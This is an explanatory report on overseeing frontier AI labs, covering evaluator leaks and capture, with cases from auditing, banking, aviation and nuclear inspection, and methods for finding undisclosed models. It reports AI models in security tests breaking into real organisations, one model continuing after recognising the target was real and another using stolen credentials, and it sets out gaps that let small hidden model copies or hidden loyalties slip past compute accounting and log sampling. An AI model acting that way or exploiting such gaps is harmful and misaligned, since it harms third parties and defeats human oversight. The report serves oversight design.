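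Anthropic began checking its records on 23 July, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Among 141,006 test runs, it found six in which a model had broken into a real organisation's systems. The six runs affected three organisations. The earliest break-ins happened in April, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular noticed them for about three months. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach by the end of July had not noticed the break-ins either.

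In four of the runs, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company, took login details and reached a database with several hundred rows of data. It carried on after recognising that the system was real. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems in the hour or so it was available. One of them belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials stolen from that system to get further into the company's systems. In the last case, an unreleased research model broke into a company's app but stopped when it concluded the target was real.

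None of this exposed Anthropic's weights or customer data, because the tests ran on separate equipment. The victims had no part in the evaluation. RAND's security levels address theft by intruders, but a test of a hacking model also has to contain the model.

Anthropic does not blame Irregular alone. Either company could have checked the network connections before the tests began or watched the logs as they ran. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on the day it found the first suspicious transcripts, and promised closer monitoring and stricter checks on its suppliers. OpenAI's announcement in August about two of its own testing partners suggests that the problem was not limited to Irregular. METR said after an initial scan that it had no evidence of agents hacking third parties during its evaluations.

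### Did outsiders reach Claude Mythos through a vendor?

The evidence that an unauthorised group used Claude Mythos Preview is fairly strong, but how the group got in is less clear. Bloomberg reported on 21 April 2026 that members of a private chat group had been using the model. According to The Next Web, they showed reporters screenshots and a live demonstration. They said they gained access on 7 April, the day Anthropic announced that a limited set of organisations could use the model for defence (Tech Brew, 2026).

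The group apparently guessed the model's web address from the way Anthropic had named earlier ones. Fortune (2026) adds that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and that the guess drew on information hackers had previously stolen from Mercor, a start-up that helps train AI models. These details are compatible, because the group could have used the contractor's account to enter a restricted system and the guessed address to find the model inside it.

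Anthropic confirmed less than some headlines implied. Gizmodo's *Some Unknown Group Is Reportedly Using Claude Mythos Without Permission* reproduces a statement in which the company said it was investigating a report of access through "one of our third-party vendor environments". Anthropic also said it had no evidence that its own systems were affected. None of the reports suggests that the group obtained the weights or used the model for cyberattacks.

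The vendor was a supplier, not an overseer, so this case is not evidence of whether evaluators can keep secrets. It does show that labs already give outside companies access to sensitive models for ordinary business reasons.

### Whether overseers leak more than labs

Overseers have lost very sensitive material, but nobody can work out from these cases how often they do so. The cases do not even count as leaks in the same sense:

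| Case | Time before discovery | How it came to light | Did protected information get out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Medicines Agency | Weeks, perhaps longer | Log-ins at unusual times | Yes, and some appeared online |
| CISA's chemical security tool | Three days | CISA noticed | No evidence that it did |
| OCC email | About 21 months | Microsoft's warning | Yes |
| IRS tax records | Nearly two years for the first set | Newspaper articles | Yes |
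| PCAOB inspection plans | Nearly two years | A KPMG partner's report | Yes, to the firm under inspection |
| METR's stolen key | Up to three weeks | METR noticed the usage | Only a key to public models |
| METR's exposed database | Not published | An independent researcher's report | METR believes not |
| Irregular's test systems | About three months | Anthropic's review | No lab secrets, but models broke into three organisations |

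Calculating a leak rate would require knowing about every leak. Several of these leaks lasted for months or years, and some came to light only because an outsider spoke up. A careful spy who reads an evaluator's files without publishing them may leave no sign. Disclosure rules also differ. American federal agencies have to tell Congress about major security incidents, so their failures are more likely to become public than those of a private lab or a small nonprofit.

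The calculation would also need the number of overseers, how long each held secrets and how sensitive those secrets were. Nobody has compiled these figures for AI evaluators, and the equivalent figures for labs are not public. Tax authorities and bank regulators are a poor comparison for six people reading training records on a lab's own laptops, because these agencies hold records on millions of people and thousands of companies.

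Even a perfect record would not settle much yet. Suppose that AI evaluators had held labs' secrets for a combined 30 years, such as ten organisations for three years each, without one serious leak. These numbers are invented. If the true risk were 2% per organisation per year, the chance of such a clean record would be:

0.98³⁰ ≈ 55%

If the risk were 10%, the chance of a clean record would be about 4%. A clean record would be evidence against a risk as high as 10%, but it would fit a risk of 2% about as well as one of 0.2%. That difference would matter a great deal to a lab considering whether to share its training methods.

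The labs' public record looks no better. Anthropic exposed the existence of Mythos Preview and the source code of Claude Code within weeks of each other, and whole models leaked after Meta and Mistral shared them. No AI evaluator is publicly known to have leaked a lab's weights or training methods, but few evaluators have ever held either, so they have had far fewer chances to leak them.

A shared register of incidents could eventually give a better answer. Labs, evaluators and government institutes would report every incident that exposed, or nearly exposed, sensitive material, along with how many people had access to it and for how long. METR's disclosure already contains much of what such a report would need. Organisations that look hard for breaches would report more of them than careless organisations, so a high count would not by itself be a sign of poor security. The register would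 also need protection, because a list of each evaluator's recent weaknesses would be useful to anyone planning a break-in.

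## Capture of overseers by the lab

An overseer that keeps a lab's secrets can still be captured, meaning that it serves the lab's interests instead of the public's. This can happen without bribes or lies. An evaluator might drop a test because the lab finds it annoying, or write "some concern" where the notes read "serious concern", and believe each choice was reasonable.

### Five forms of capture

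The most familiar cause of capture is money. An evaluator that earns fees from a lab has a reason to keep the lab happy, and a stronger one if the two also do other business. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) note in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and ignored signs of fraud.

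The hope of a job at the company they oversee can sway individual overseers, as when staff of America's audit regulator took inspection plans to KPMG. American law makes senior bank examiners wait a year after leaving their agency before they can work for a bank they examined. Koivula and Tlaie write that evaluators who used to work at AI companies may still own shares they cannot yet sell.

An evaluator that takes no money from a lab may still depend on the lab for access, because the lab's frontier models are not available elsewhere. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know, explicitly or implicitly, that their privileged access "comes at a cost".

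Overseers can also depend on the lab for information. If the lab picks the documents and supplies the experts who explain them, even an honest and well-funded overseer may reach the lab's conclusion because they were shown no evidence against it.

The last form is a shared outlook. People who have similar training, read the same papers and eat lunch together tend to find the same risks alarming and the same shortcuts normal. This can happen without any reward or threat, and the people it affects are unlikely to notice.

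### Capture, agreement and lack of skill

An overseer may agree with a lab because the evidence supports the lab's position. METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's models were low in July 2026, which is little evidence for or against METR's independence. METR's public criticisms of Anthropic are more informative. METR has said that one Anthropic report did not support its own conclusion and that another understated how fast the company's research was accelerating. A thoroughly captured evaluator would not have published those findings, but milder capture could still have affected what METR left out.

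Poor work can look like capture too. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), researchers said that test results often fail to predict how a model will behave in other settings. An unskilled evaluator misses real problems more often than it reports false ones, so its errors mostly favour the lab, as a captured evaluator's would.

A planted fault would better distinguish an unskilled evaluator from a captured one. A third party could secretly add a model organism, trained to misbehave in a known way, to a set of models under review. An unskilled evaluator would miss the fault, while a captured one would find it and play it down in its report. Anyone allowed to read both the report and the evaluator's working notes could then see the discrepancy.

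### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on the effect of money comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Industrial plants there had to submit a yearly audit, and each plant hired and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to change these terms for about half of 473 plants, which they chose at random. The experiment lasted two years and made four changes:

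1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit. Other plants reported paying about 24,000, which was less than the likely cost of taking the required samples.
3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

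Under the old system, auditors falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit in 29% of audits, and many of the reported readings were just below the limit. Auditors in the reformed system were 80% less likely to make such a false report, which lowers the rate to about 6%.

Some auditing firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported higher pollution at the plants where the reforms applied. Lack of skill therefore cannot explain the false reports, since the same firms reported more accurately when they had an incentive to be honest.

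The plants' pollution also fell, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations relative to the other plants. This figure is less certain than the one for false reports, because a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group contributed to it. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the fall shrank to 0.11, although they had reasons to think those readings were genuine. Most of the improvement came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so honest audits changed behaviour mainly where it was likely to act on them.

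The experiment cannot show which reform mattered most, because every plant in the reformed group got the whole package. But reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the reforms depend on each other. Without random assignment, for example, an auditor with a reputation for leniency would still attract customers, whoever paid the fee.

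False reporting persisted under Gujarat's old system despite rules that look strict on paper. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, risked losing it for false reports, and could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

The results apply only partly to AI. Gujarat's auditors spent about three days a year at a plant, so the experiment provides little evidence about what happens to evaluators who work beside a lab's staff for months. 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* notes that the regulator formally took part in the study from the start. No AI regulator has yet sponsored a comparable trial.

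### Resident examiners at the New York Fed

Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station in large banks. The history of those examiners also shows the risk of capture. After the 2008 financial crisis, the president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, why its supervisors had not done more to prevent it. Beim interviewed about two dozen people, mostly Fed staff. His 2009 internal report described employees who were afraid to contradict their superiors, a habit of seeking consensus that weakened criticism, and examiners who deferred to the banks. One person told him they saw capture set in within their first three weeks on the job.

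The New York Fed then hired more specialists, including Carmen Segarra, a lawyer it placed at Goldman Sachs in late 2011. She secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings and conversations, which the news organisation ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* reported on in 2014. In the recordings, a superior pressed her to soften her finding that Goldman lacked an adequate policy on conflicts of interest. She refused, and the Fed dismissed her in May 2012, after about seven months.

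The New York Fed denied that it had fired Segarra for her findings. The courts dismissed her lawsuit on legal grounds, without deciding whether she was right about Goldman. She made the recordings and was a party to the dispute, so they may give a partial picture. But Beim had described the same deference two years before she arrived, and he had no dispute with the New York Fed, which commissioned his report.

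Goldman did not choose or pay these examiners, and the law entitled them to see its records. They still wanted the bank's cooperation, because an examiner who has to force every document out of a bank gets less done. A legal right of access and public funding would therefore protect AI evaluators from some pressures, but not from the wish to stay on good terms with people they see every day.

### Boeing's delegates and Huawei's evaluators

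The Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies American aircraft, lets some employees of manufacturers check designs on its behalf. The Boeing employees with this role, known as delegates, knew the aircraft far better than most government engineers, but Boeing paid and promoted them. A 2020 investigation by the House of Representatives' transport committee reported the results of a 2016 company survey of the delegates. Of those who responded, 39% said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

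The 737 MAX had new software, MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down in response to a single faulty sensor. In 2013 Boeing staff proposed describing MCAS to outsiders as part of an existing system, because a new function might require more certification work and pilot training. The committee found that one of the delegates agreed to this. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Capture of the delegates was only one cause, because Boeing also kept information from the FAA itself. In 2021 the company agreed to pay over $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge that it had conspired to defraud the agency.

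Britain's Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre had the same apparent weakness. From 2010 it examined the Chinese company's telecoms equipment for security flaws. Its staff had government security clearance, but Huawei paid them. A parliamentary committee objected in 2013 that the company was in effect policing itself. Yet in 2019 the centre's oversight board reported serious and systematic defects in Huawei's engineering. In one product, the centre found 70 full copies of four versions of the same security library, some with known flaws. It also could not confirm that the code it had inspected was the code running in British networks. The board could give only limited assurance that Britain could manage the risks.

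Huawei funded the centre but did not get a favourable report, and the centre's other ties help explain why. A senior British intelligence official chaired the oversight board, which reported to the national security adviser. Outside accountants checked every year that the staff could work independently of Huawei. The staff also needed security clearances to keep their jobs, so their careers depended on the British government at least as much as on the company. This arrangement might have failed if the government had wanted a reassuring answer. The board criticised Huawei's engineering without blaming the Chinese state for the defects, which suggests it wasn't simply looking for reasons to exclude the company either.

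### Who pays AI evaluators

Anthropic pays its first embedded evaluator. On 18 September 2026, it announced that Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consultancy Accenture, would test its models and safeguards. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, and that there is "no settled system for funding independent evaluation". According to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, Anthropic would prefer pooled or government money in the long term, but is paying Accenture directly because the work is important and urgent.

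Accenture probably has a larger financial interest in Anthropic than the evaluation fee. Even if all of Anthropic's $1 billion went to Accenture, it would come to $200 million a year, or about 0.3% of Accenture's annual revenue of roughly $70 billion. The two companies were already business partners. In December 2025, they announced a joint business group and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude (Anthropic, 2025). Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, adds that Accenture uses Claude Code on a larger scale than any other customer. Accenture earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so a report that scared them away from Claude would hurt its sales.

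AI Evaluator Forum's public letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), published on the same day, would rule this out. It says that evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the labs and should accept no payment that depends on their findings. American rules likewise forbid financial auditors from having close business relationships with the companies they audit. Anthropic's own criteria call for financial independence and rule out holding equity in the company.

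Accenture's size gives it some protection that a start-up would lack, since it could survive losing Anthropic as a partner. It also plans to evaluate other developers, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. More clients would make it less dependent on any one of them, but would also give it a reason to seek a reputation as an evaluator that labs find easy to work with.

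METR relies on donors instead. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024, according to CNBC. It took no payment from OpenAI for investigating the attack on Hugging Face, and according to Tom's Guide, its assessment of Claude Opus 5.5 was also unpaid.

METR has still received benefits in kind. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* says that Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies had given it non-public access and computing credits. OpenAI also covered the AI tokens used in the Hugging Face investigation. Such credits matter less than fees because an evaluator can't use them to pay expenses such as rent, but without them it might not be able to afford a large test.

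Overseers funded by donors can still share a lab's outlook. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, and other critics have questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR replied that it accepts no funding from AI companies or their executives, AFP reports. That addresses concerns about company money, but not about friendships or shared beliefs. Those beliefs could also make METR harsher, since people who worry about AI have little desire to reassure the public without good reason.

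Dependence on labs for access is harder to avoid. METR and Redwood Research admitted that fear of deterring developers from inviting outsiders shaped their Hugging Face report. The fear is partly public-spirited, because the public might learn less if a report scared labs away from evaluators. But the same reasoning would justify softening every report slightly, without the labs ever making a threat. METR deserves credit for the admission, though readers still can't tell which sentences would have been harsher.

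The prospect of being bought by a lab can influence an assessor organisation, much as the prospect of a job can influence an individual. According to thezvi, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire, one of its four assessors, for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is evidence of independence, but an assessor whose owners might one day sell to the lab still has a reason to avoid antagonising it.

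### How leak prevention can help capture

Several measures that protect a lab's secrets also make its overseers easier to influence. Having lab employees watch evaluators at work may prevent theft, but evaluators also turn to those employees when they are confused. After a few months, the evaluators may have come to understand the lab through one helpful employee's explanations. Evaluators who are never alone also cannot discuss a suspicion privately before they are ready to defend it to the lab.

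Banning evaluators from working for several labs at once makes them more dependent on the lab they work for. An organisation with a single contract loses all its work if the lab drops it, compared with a quarter if it had four equal contracts. If the ban also covered jobs at rival labs after the assignment, the assessed lab would be the evaluator's most obvious next employer in the industry. The lab could avoid this by agreeing not to hire its evaluators for the same period.

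Labs also have a security reason to choose their evaluators, since they do not want strangers to have access to their models. But selection can distort the results even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose five evaluators would put the yearly chance of a serious incident at 1%, 2%, 4%, 8% and 10%, an average of 5%. A lab that picked the two with the lowest estimates would get an average of 1.5%. OpenAI's power to approve many of the individual evaluators, which Mother Jones criticised, allows a finer selection.

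Controls on information can have a similar effect. thezvi reports that under Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI, Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This keeps gossip and misunderstandings out of the report, but it also lets OpenAI decide which of its employees' remarks become usable evidence. Apollo may still say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. METR had a related problem in its 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report, because all the non-public evidence came from Anthropic.

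### Remedies and the leaks they add

| Remedy | What it works against | What it leaves in place | Added leak risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating staff | Personal ties, shared outlook | Dependence on fees and access | More people learn the secrets |
| Pooled funding | Dependence on fees | Dependence on access and information | Almost none |
| Random assignment | The lab's choice of evaluator, hope of repeat business | Dependence on information | Each evaluator collects several labs' secrets over time |
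| Rival overseers | Softened findings, blind spots | Dependence on information, if both see the same files | More people and more systems |

The case for rotation is the weakest. Gujarat's three-year limit did not prevent false reports, because the next auditor also needed the plant's money. Rotation should work better against friendships, which were not the main problem in Gujarat, but it exposes the lab's secrets to more people. A team of six that changes every three years exposes them to 12 people over six years, while a team that changes every year exposes them to 36. New evaluators also need time to learn how the lab works, and they rely more on its explanations while they are learning.

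Pooled funding is the easiest remedy to reconcile with security, because it doesn't require sharing information. The labs could pay into a fund that they do not control. For example, a levy of 0.1% on companies with combined revenues of $100 billion would raise $100 million a year, more than METR's recent commitments. Koivula and Tlaie point to the German TÜV associations as a model. After a boiler explosion at a brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded a body to inspect and insure steam boilers. An inspector who also insures a boiler loses money if it explodes, which is a better incentive than a flat fee. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter makes a more modest request, for funding that evaluators can count on even after they publish unflattering findings. Without that promise, people close to the labs who ran the pool could punish a critic as effectively as a lab could.

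Random assignment would stop a lab from choosing its own evaluators, which pooled funding does not do. It needs a list of evaluators who have already passed security checks, and someone with the authority to make a lab accept the result. A lab could still object to a particular person if it gave a reason, as providers can under the EU's rules. But few organisations are qualified. If only five are on the list, each will probably have worked in most of the leading labs within a few years, so a break-in at one evaluator could again expose several labs at once.

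Rival overseers can catch softened findings even when the lab chooses the main evaluator. Under the letter's proposal, labs would embed several organisations and let them tell the public where they disagree. Two full teams would double the number of outsiders with access, but the Gujarat spot checks suggest an alternative that requires less access. If an evaluator softens five of its 20 findings, a second evaluator who re-examines four of the 20 at random has a 72% chance of picking at least one softened finding. The second evaluator needs to see only the evidence behind those four.

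The spot-checkers in Gujarat could measure the same chimney with the same instruments as the original auditors. Two AI evaluators may disagree about a model because neither can reliably measure what they are looking for, so a difference between their reports would not show that either was captured. A bonus for matching the second opinion, like the one in Gujarat, might then lead evaluators to guess what their colleagues will say. Spot checks would work best on questions with a definite answer, such as whether a monitor covered every agent or how often a model cheated on a fixed set of tasks. For broader judgements, the second evaluator would help more by publishing its reasoning, including its disagreements with the first.

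## Finding models and projects the lab has not disclosed

An undisclosed model is any model, training run or project that the lab has not told its overseers about. Good tests and independent evaluators offer little protection against undisclosed models, because they examine only what the lab has declared. For example, two rival evaluators who read the same files will both miss a model that those files don't mention.

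Nuclear inspectors distinguish between whether a declaration is correct, meaning nothing in it is false, and whether it is complete, meaning nothing is left out. If a lab lists four models and describes each accurately but has a fifth, its declaration is correct but incomplete. An overseer can check correctness by working through the list, but to check completeness they have to search for something that isn't on it, often without knowing what it would look like.

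### Iraq, North Korea and Iran

Until 1991 the IAEA mostly checked whether countries' declarations were correct. Iraq had declared its research reactors and their fuel, and inspectors who regularly visited the Tuwaitha nuclear centre found the fuel where it was supposed to be. After the Gulf War, inspectors with much wider powers discovered a secret programme to enrich uranium for weapons, which had employed thousands of people. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings the earlier inspectors did not visit. Iraq's main enrichment method used giant magnets, and most experts had considered it obsolete since the 1940s, so few people were looking for it.

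The IAEA's members responded with the Additional Protocol, whose model text dates from 1997. A state that accepts it must declare much more, including uranium mines, factories that make parts for enrichment machines, and some research that involves no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit more places at 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already at the site. They can also wipe surfaces to collect dust that may hold the traces enrichment tends to leave. Even so, the agency can report only that it has found no indication of undeclared activity, which does not prove there is none.

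Checking whether a declaration is correct sometimes reveals that it is incomplete. In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium once, but samples taken by the International Atomic Energy Agency suggested that it had done so several times. The agency asked to inspect two sites that it suspected held waste from the separation. North Korea refused, and in March 1993 it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The inspectors had good evidence that North Korea had left plutonium out of its declaration, but they could not establish how much.

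Outsiders exposed the best-known undeclared nuclear site. In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group in exile revealed that Iran was building a large nuclear facility at Natanz, which turned out to be an enrichment plant. The group's source is disputed, and some analysts suspect an intelligence service. Iran had not accepted the Additional Protocol, and it argued that its existing agreement required it to declare a plant only 180 days before nuclear material arrived. Its argument about the plant had some merit, but the International Atomic Energy Agency found in 2003 that Iran had also failed to report uranium it imported in 1991. A lab could make a similar argument about a model it has not yet put on the market, so disclosure rules need to state both what a lab must declare and when.

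### What a lab could leave out

A new large model is the most obvious thing for a lab to hide, but it is also the hardest. Smaller omissions need fewer chips and fewer people:

| Undisclosed item | Computing power it needs | People who would probably know |
|---|---|---|
| Training run for a large new model | Thousands of chips for months | Dozens or hundreds of staff, and some suppliers |
| Modified copy of a declared model | Very little | A small team |
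| Internal deployment of a model | Depends on how many copies run | Its users and some of the staff who run the servers |
| Hidden loyalty in a declared model | Almost none beyond ordinary training | Perhaps one or two people |

The last column is guesswork, because labs do not publish how many people know about each project.

A lab can disclose a model to overseers without telling the public about it. METR's November assessment of Anthropic covered three unreleased models whose training had ended between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, along with an unreleased model from 2022. METR called the recent ones Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, codenames that Anthropic had given it. METR knew about these models because Anthropic had told it, so the assessment is not evidence that METR could have found them on its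 own.

A lab may also have good reasons to keep a model from the public. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi discusses Model 2, which scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. He suggests that Anthropic might have built Model 2 for specialised internal work or might consider it too dangerous to release.

The same risk report covers events only up to 15 July, so it could not have included a model that finished training in September, however honest Anthropic was. A declaration is complete only as of a certain date, and a lab that finishes a new model every month or two can quickly make it out of date.

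Leaving out a few models can change an overseer's conclusions even if the rest of the lab's disclosure is accurate. thezvi notes that adding Anthropic's latest internal models to the data raised the estimated acceleration of its progress from about 1.7 times to about 1.9 times. With the public models alone, one could still argue that progress had jumped once, with no lasting change in speed.

### Accounting for computing power

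Training a large model takes so many chips for so long that an overseer can look for the computing power it used. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) explains how a lab might use a method called compute accounting to prove that it has not trained a model above a certain size. The lab gives verifiable evidence of every job its data centres ran and shows that these jobs add up to the data centres' full capacity, which leaves no room for another large run.

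Suppose a lab has 100,000 chips, each of which can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume they achieve 40% of that speed. Over 90 days, they perform:

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.40 × 90 × 86,400 ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations

If the lab can account for only 95% of this, the missing 5% is about 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that OpenAI used about 2.1 × 10²⁵ to train GPT-4. A lab with a 5% gap over three months could therefore hide a training run about three-quarters as large as GPT-4's. Training methods have improved since GPT-4 came out in 2023, so the same number of operations would now produce a better model.

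The gap might also be an ordinary error. If the chips ran at 42% of their maximum speed and the overseer assumed 40%, the estimate would be off by the same 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes another source of error. Chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, so a lab might declare a run of 10²⁵ operations when its chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵. An honest lab's account could then fall short by 5 × 10²⁴ operations unless everyone agreed beforehand on what to count.

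The IAEA has the same difficulty with large plants. It treats 8 kg of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb. If a plant processes 8,000 kg a year and inspectors can measure that amount to within 1%, their margin of error is 80 kg, or ten bombs' worth. Inspectors therefore also rely on seals, cameras and frequent visits.

An overseer must also check that each declared job was what the lab claims. Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the weights they are working on, and that the lab keep records of how it trained each model. An inspector would choose chips at random and have the lab repeat a short stretch of training to see whether it produced the saved snapshot. If an undisclosed run used 5% of the chips, checking 60 chips at random would give a 95% chance of picking at least one from that run. Inspectors would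 also have to track chip sales to know which chips existed.

Compute accounting covers only part of the problem. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the task into four checks: 

1. The declared models and their outputs came from the declared work.
2. The declared models, data and code have the properties the rules require.
3. The lab has accounted for all use of its known data centres.
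4. Nobody has a hidden data centre, or a large scattered collection of chips, that could be used to break the rules.

A perfectly balanced account satisfies only the third check. Working out how efficiently a given job should run and how much power it should use would help narrow the 5% gap, and Baker and colleagues list this as an open problem. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack et al., 2025) also examines how states could combine several methods to verify one another's AI work.

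An overseer can act before proving that a hidden model exists. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could treat a refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself. Likewise, an AI lab might have a fixed number of days to explain a gap. If it failed to do so, the overseer would publish the size of the gap and the fact that the lab hadn't explained it. This would be fairer if the overseer and the lab had agreed beforehand on how large a gap ordinary errors could cause.

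### Power bills and purchase records

Outside companies keep some of the best evidence about a lab's computers. A chipmaker knows how many chips it delivered, a cloud provider knows how many it rented out, and an electricity company knows how much power a site used. Changing these records would require help from outside the lab.

If the lab in the example declared 100,000 chips but suppliers' records showed 108,000, the extra 8,000 could perform about 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days, more than Epoch AI estimates were used to train GPT-4. The extra chips might instead be broken, in storage or on a delayed ship, which an inspector could check by counting them. The count would also have to include rented chips, since a lab may use several cloud providers.

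Electricity use is a rougher guide. If each chip draws about 1.4 kW, including its share of the server and cooling, 100,000 chips draw 140 MW. An undisclosed project using 5% of the chips would draw 7 MW, but it would raise the total by that much only if those chips would otherwise be switched off. If they would otherwise be running other jobs, the total would hardly change. Baker and colleagues therefore propose combining power meters with checks on the declared jobs.

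Purchase and power records are better suited to finding a whole undeclared data centre, which needs land, cooling equipment and a grid connection. Baker and colleagues suggest supplementing these records with satellite images and other public information. An overseer can examine this evidence without reading anything about the lab's models, so doing so adds little risk of leaking the lab's training methods.

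### Why small copies escape these accounts

A lab can turn a declared model into something quite different with very little extra training. As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations for each parameter and each token. Suppose a model uses 100 billion parameters for each token, and someone fine-tunes it on 100 million tokens of new examples:

6 × 10¹¹ × 10⁸ = 6 × 10¹⁹ operations

The data centre in the example performs 4 × 10¹⁹ operations every second, so the whole job is about a second and a half of its work. Even an account accurate to one part in 100,000 wouldn't show it. Yet this much training could be enough to remove a model's safeguards or make it better at one dangerous task.

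Running the copy takes more computing power than making it, but still not much. Generating a token requires about two operations per parameter. A thousand copies that each write 50 tokens a second would need 10¹⁶ operations a second, which 25 of the 100,000 chips could supply at 40% efficiency. Chips are usually less efficient at running models than at training them, but even 250 chips would be only 0.25% of the total. A thousand AI agents working around the clock on one group's private project could matter a great deal.

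Baker and colleagues deliberately limit their study to work that uses thousands of chips for months, so that rules can cover frontier AI without intruding on smaller projects. This limit makes sense between states, which mainly want to know whether a rival is training a powerful model. It is a more serious weakness inside a lab that already has a powerful model, because an insider doesn't need to train another one.

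A model with a hidden loyalty leaves even less evidence in these accounts. The lab has listed the model, the accounts include its training run, and the computing power adds up. The lab hasn't disclosed the loyalty, perhaps because most of its own leaders don't know about it. To find it, overseers would have to examine the training data and the model itself.

Modifying or running even a small copy of a model requires access to its weights. If a lab requires two people to approve each use of the weights and records every machine that loads them, an overseer has a much better way to look for unexplained copies than any account of computing power, as long as people with something to hide cannot alter the records.

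### Sampling job logs

A lab's computers usually record who started each program, how many chips it used, and how long it ran. An overseer could pick some of these programs at random and ask the lab to explain each one, using the program's code and results. If an undisclosed project accounted for 1% of the programs, a random sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of its programs.

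The chance would be about the same whether the lab had run 100,000 jobs or ten million. But if the project accounted for only one job in 10,000, the same sample would include it only 3% of the time, and the overseer would need to sample about 30,000 jobs to get back to 95%.

The overseer also has to recognise a suspicious job when it is sampled. A job from an undisclosed project may look like any other experiment, particularly if the overseer cannot tell why a lab would want it. If reviewers recognise only half of the suspicious jobs they see, their chance of catching at least one with 300 samples falls from 95% to 78%.

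A large training run might be a single entry among a million jobs, so an overseer who sampled jobs at random would almost certainly miss it. If the overseer sampled hours of chip time instead, a run that used 5% of the total would have a 95% chance of appearing among 60 samples. Small copies of a model use little chip time, so an overseer looking for both large runs and small copies would need to sample jobs as well as chip time, and check the log of who accessed the weights.

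All of this assumes that the log is complete. If the lab leaves some jobs out of the log, the overseer cannot find them by sampling it, just as careful reading of the first transcripts from the Hugging Face attack could not reveal what was in the missing ones. The overseer can check the log against other records. For example, the chip hours in the log should match the total from compute accounting, and each job that used a model should match an entry in the record of access to the weights.

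Logs can also leak secrets, since the names and sizes of a thousand experiments would show a rival what the lab considers promising. To limit this risk, the overseer could read the log on the lab's machines and leave with only the number of jobs sampled and the number left unexplained. Baker and colleagues similarly prefer that labs report their work through technologies that keep the details confidential.

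### Private interviews

Employees can explain things that no log contains, such as why a team stopped coming to meetings. In 2025 METR used interviews to check Anthropic's written answers about two of its models. It also asked the company whether it could confirm each of ten assumptions, several of which concerned whether METR had been given complete information. Anthropic had to say whether the models had any surprising abilities that METR had not heard about, and whether its researchers knew anything else essential to judging the models' dangerous capabilities.

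METR asked Anthropic to let its employees read the answers, so that anyone who knew they were wrong could object. It also wanted to interview employees who had not seen the answers. Anthropic posted an open call for volunteers on its internal messaging service, and METR could privately contact the volunteers and other employees. By the time it published its review, METR had managed to interview only one person, whose account did not differ substantially from the company's.

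Follow-up questions were more useful than the interview. Anthropic first told METR that its training put negligible pressure on what the model wrote in its reasoning. This mattered because such pressure can teach a model to hide what it is thinking. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. This seems to have been an honest mistake, but it shows that even a cooperative lab can give an overseer a wrong answer about its own models.

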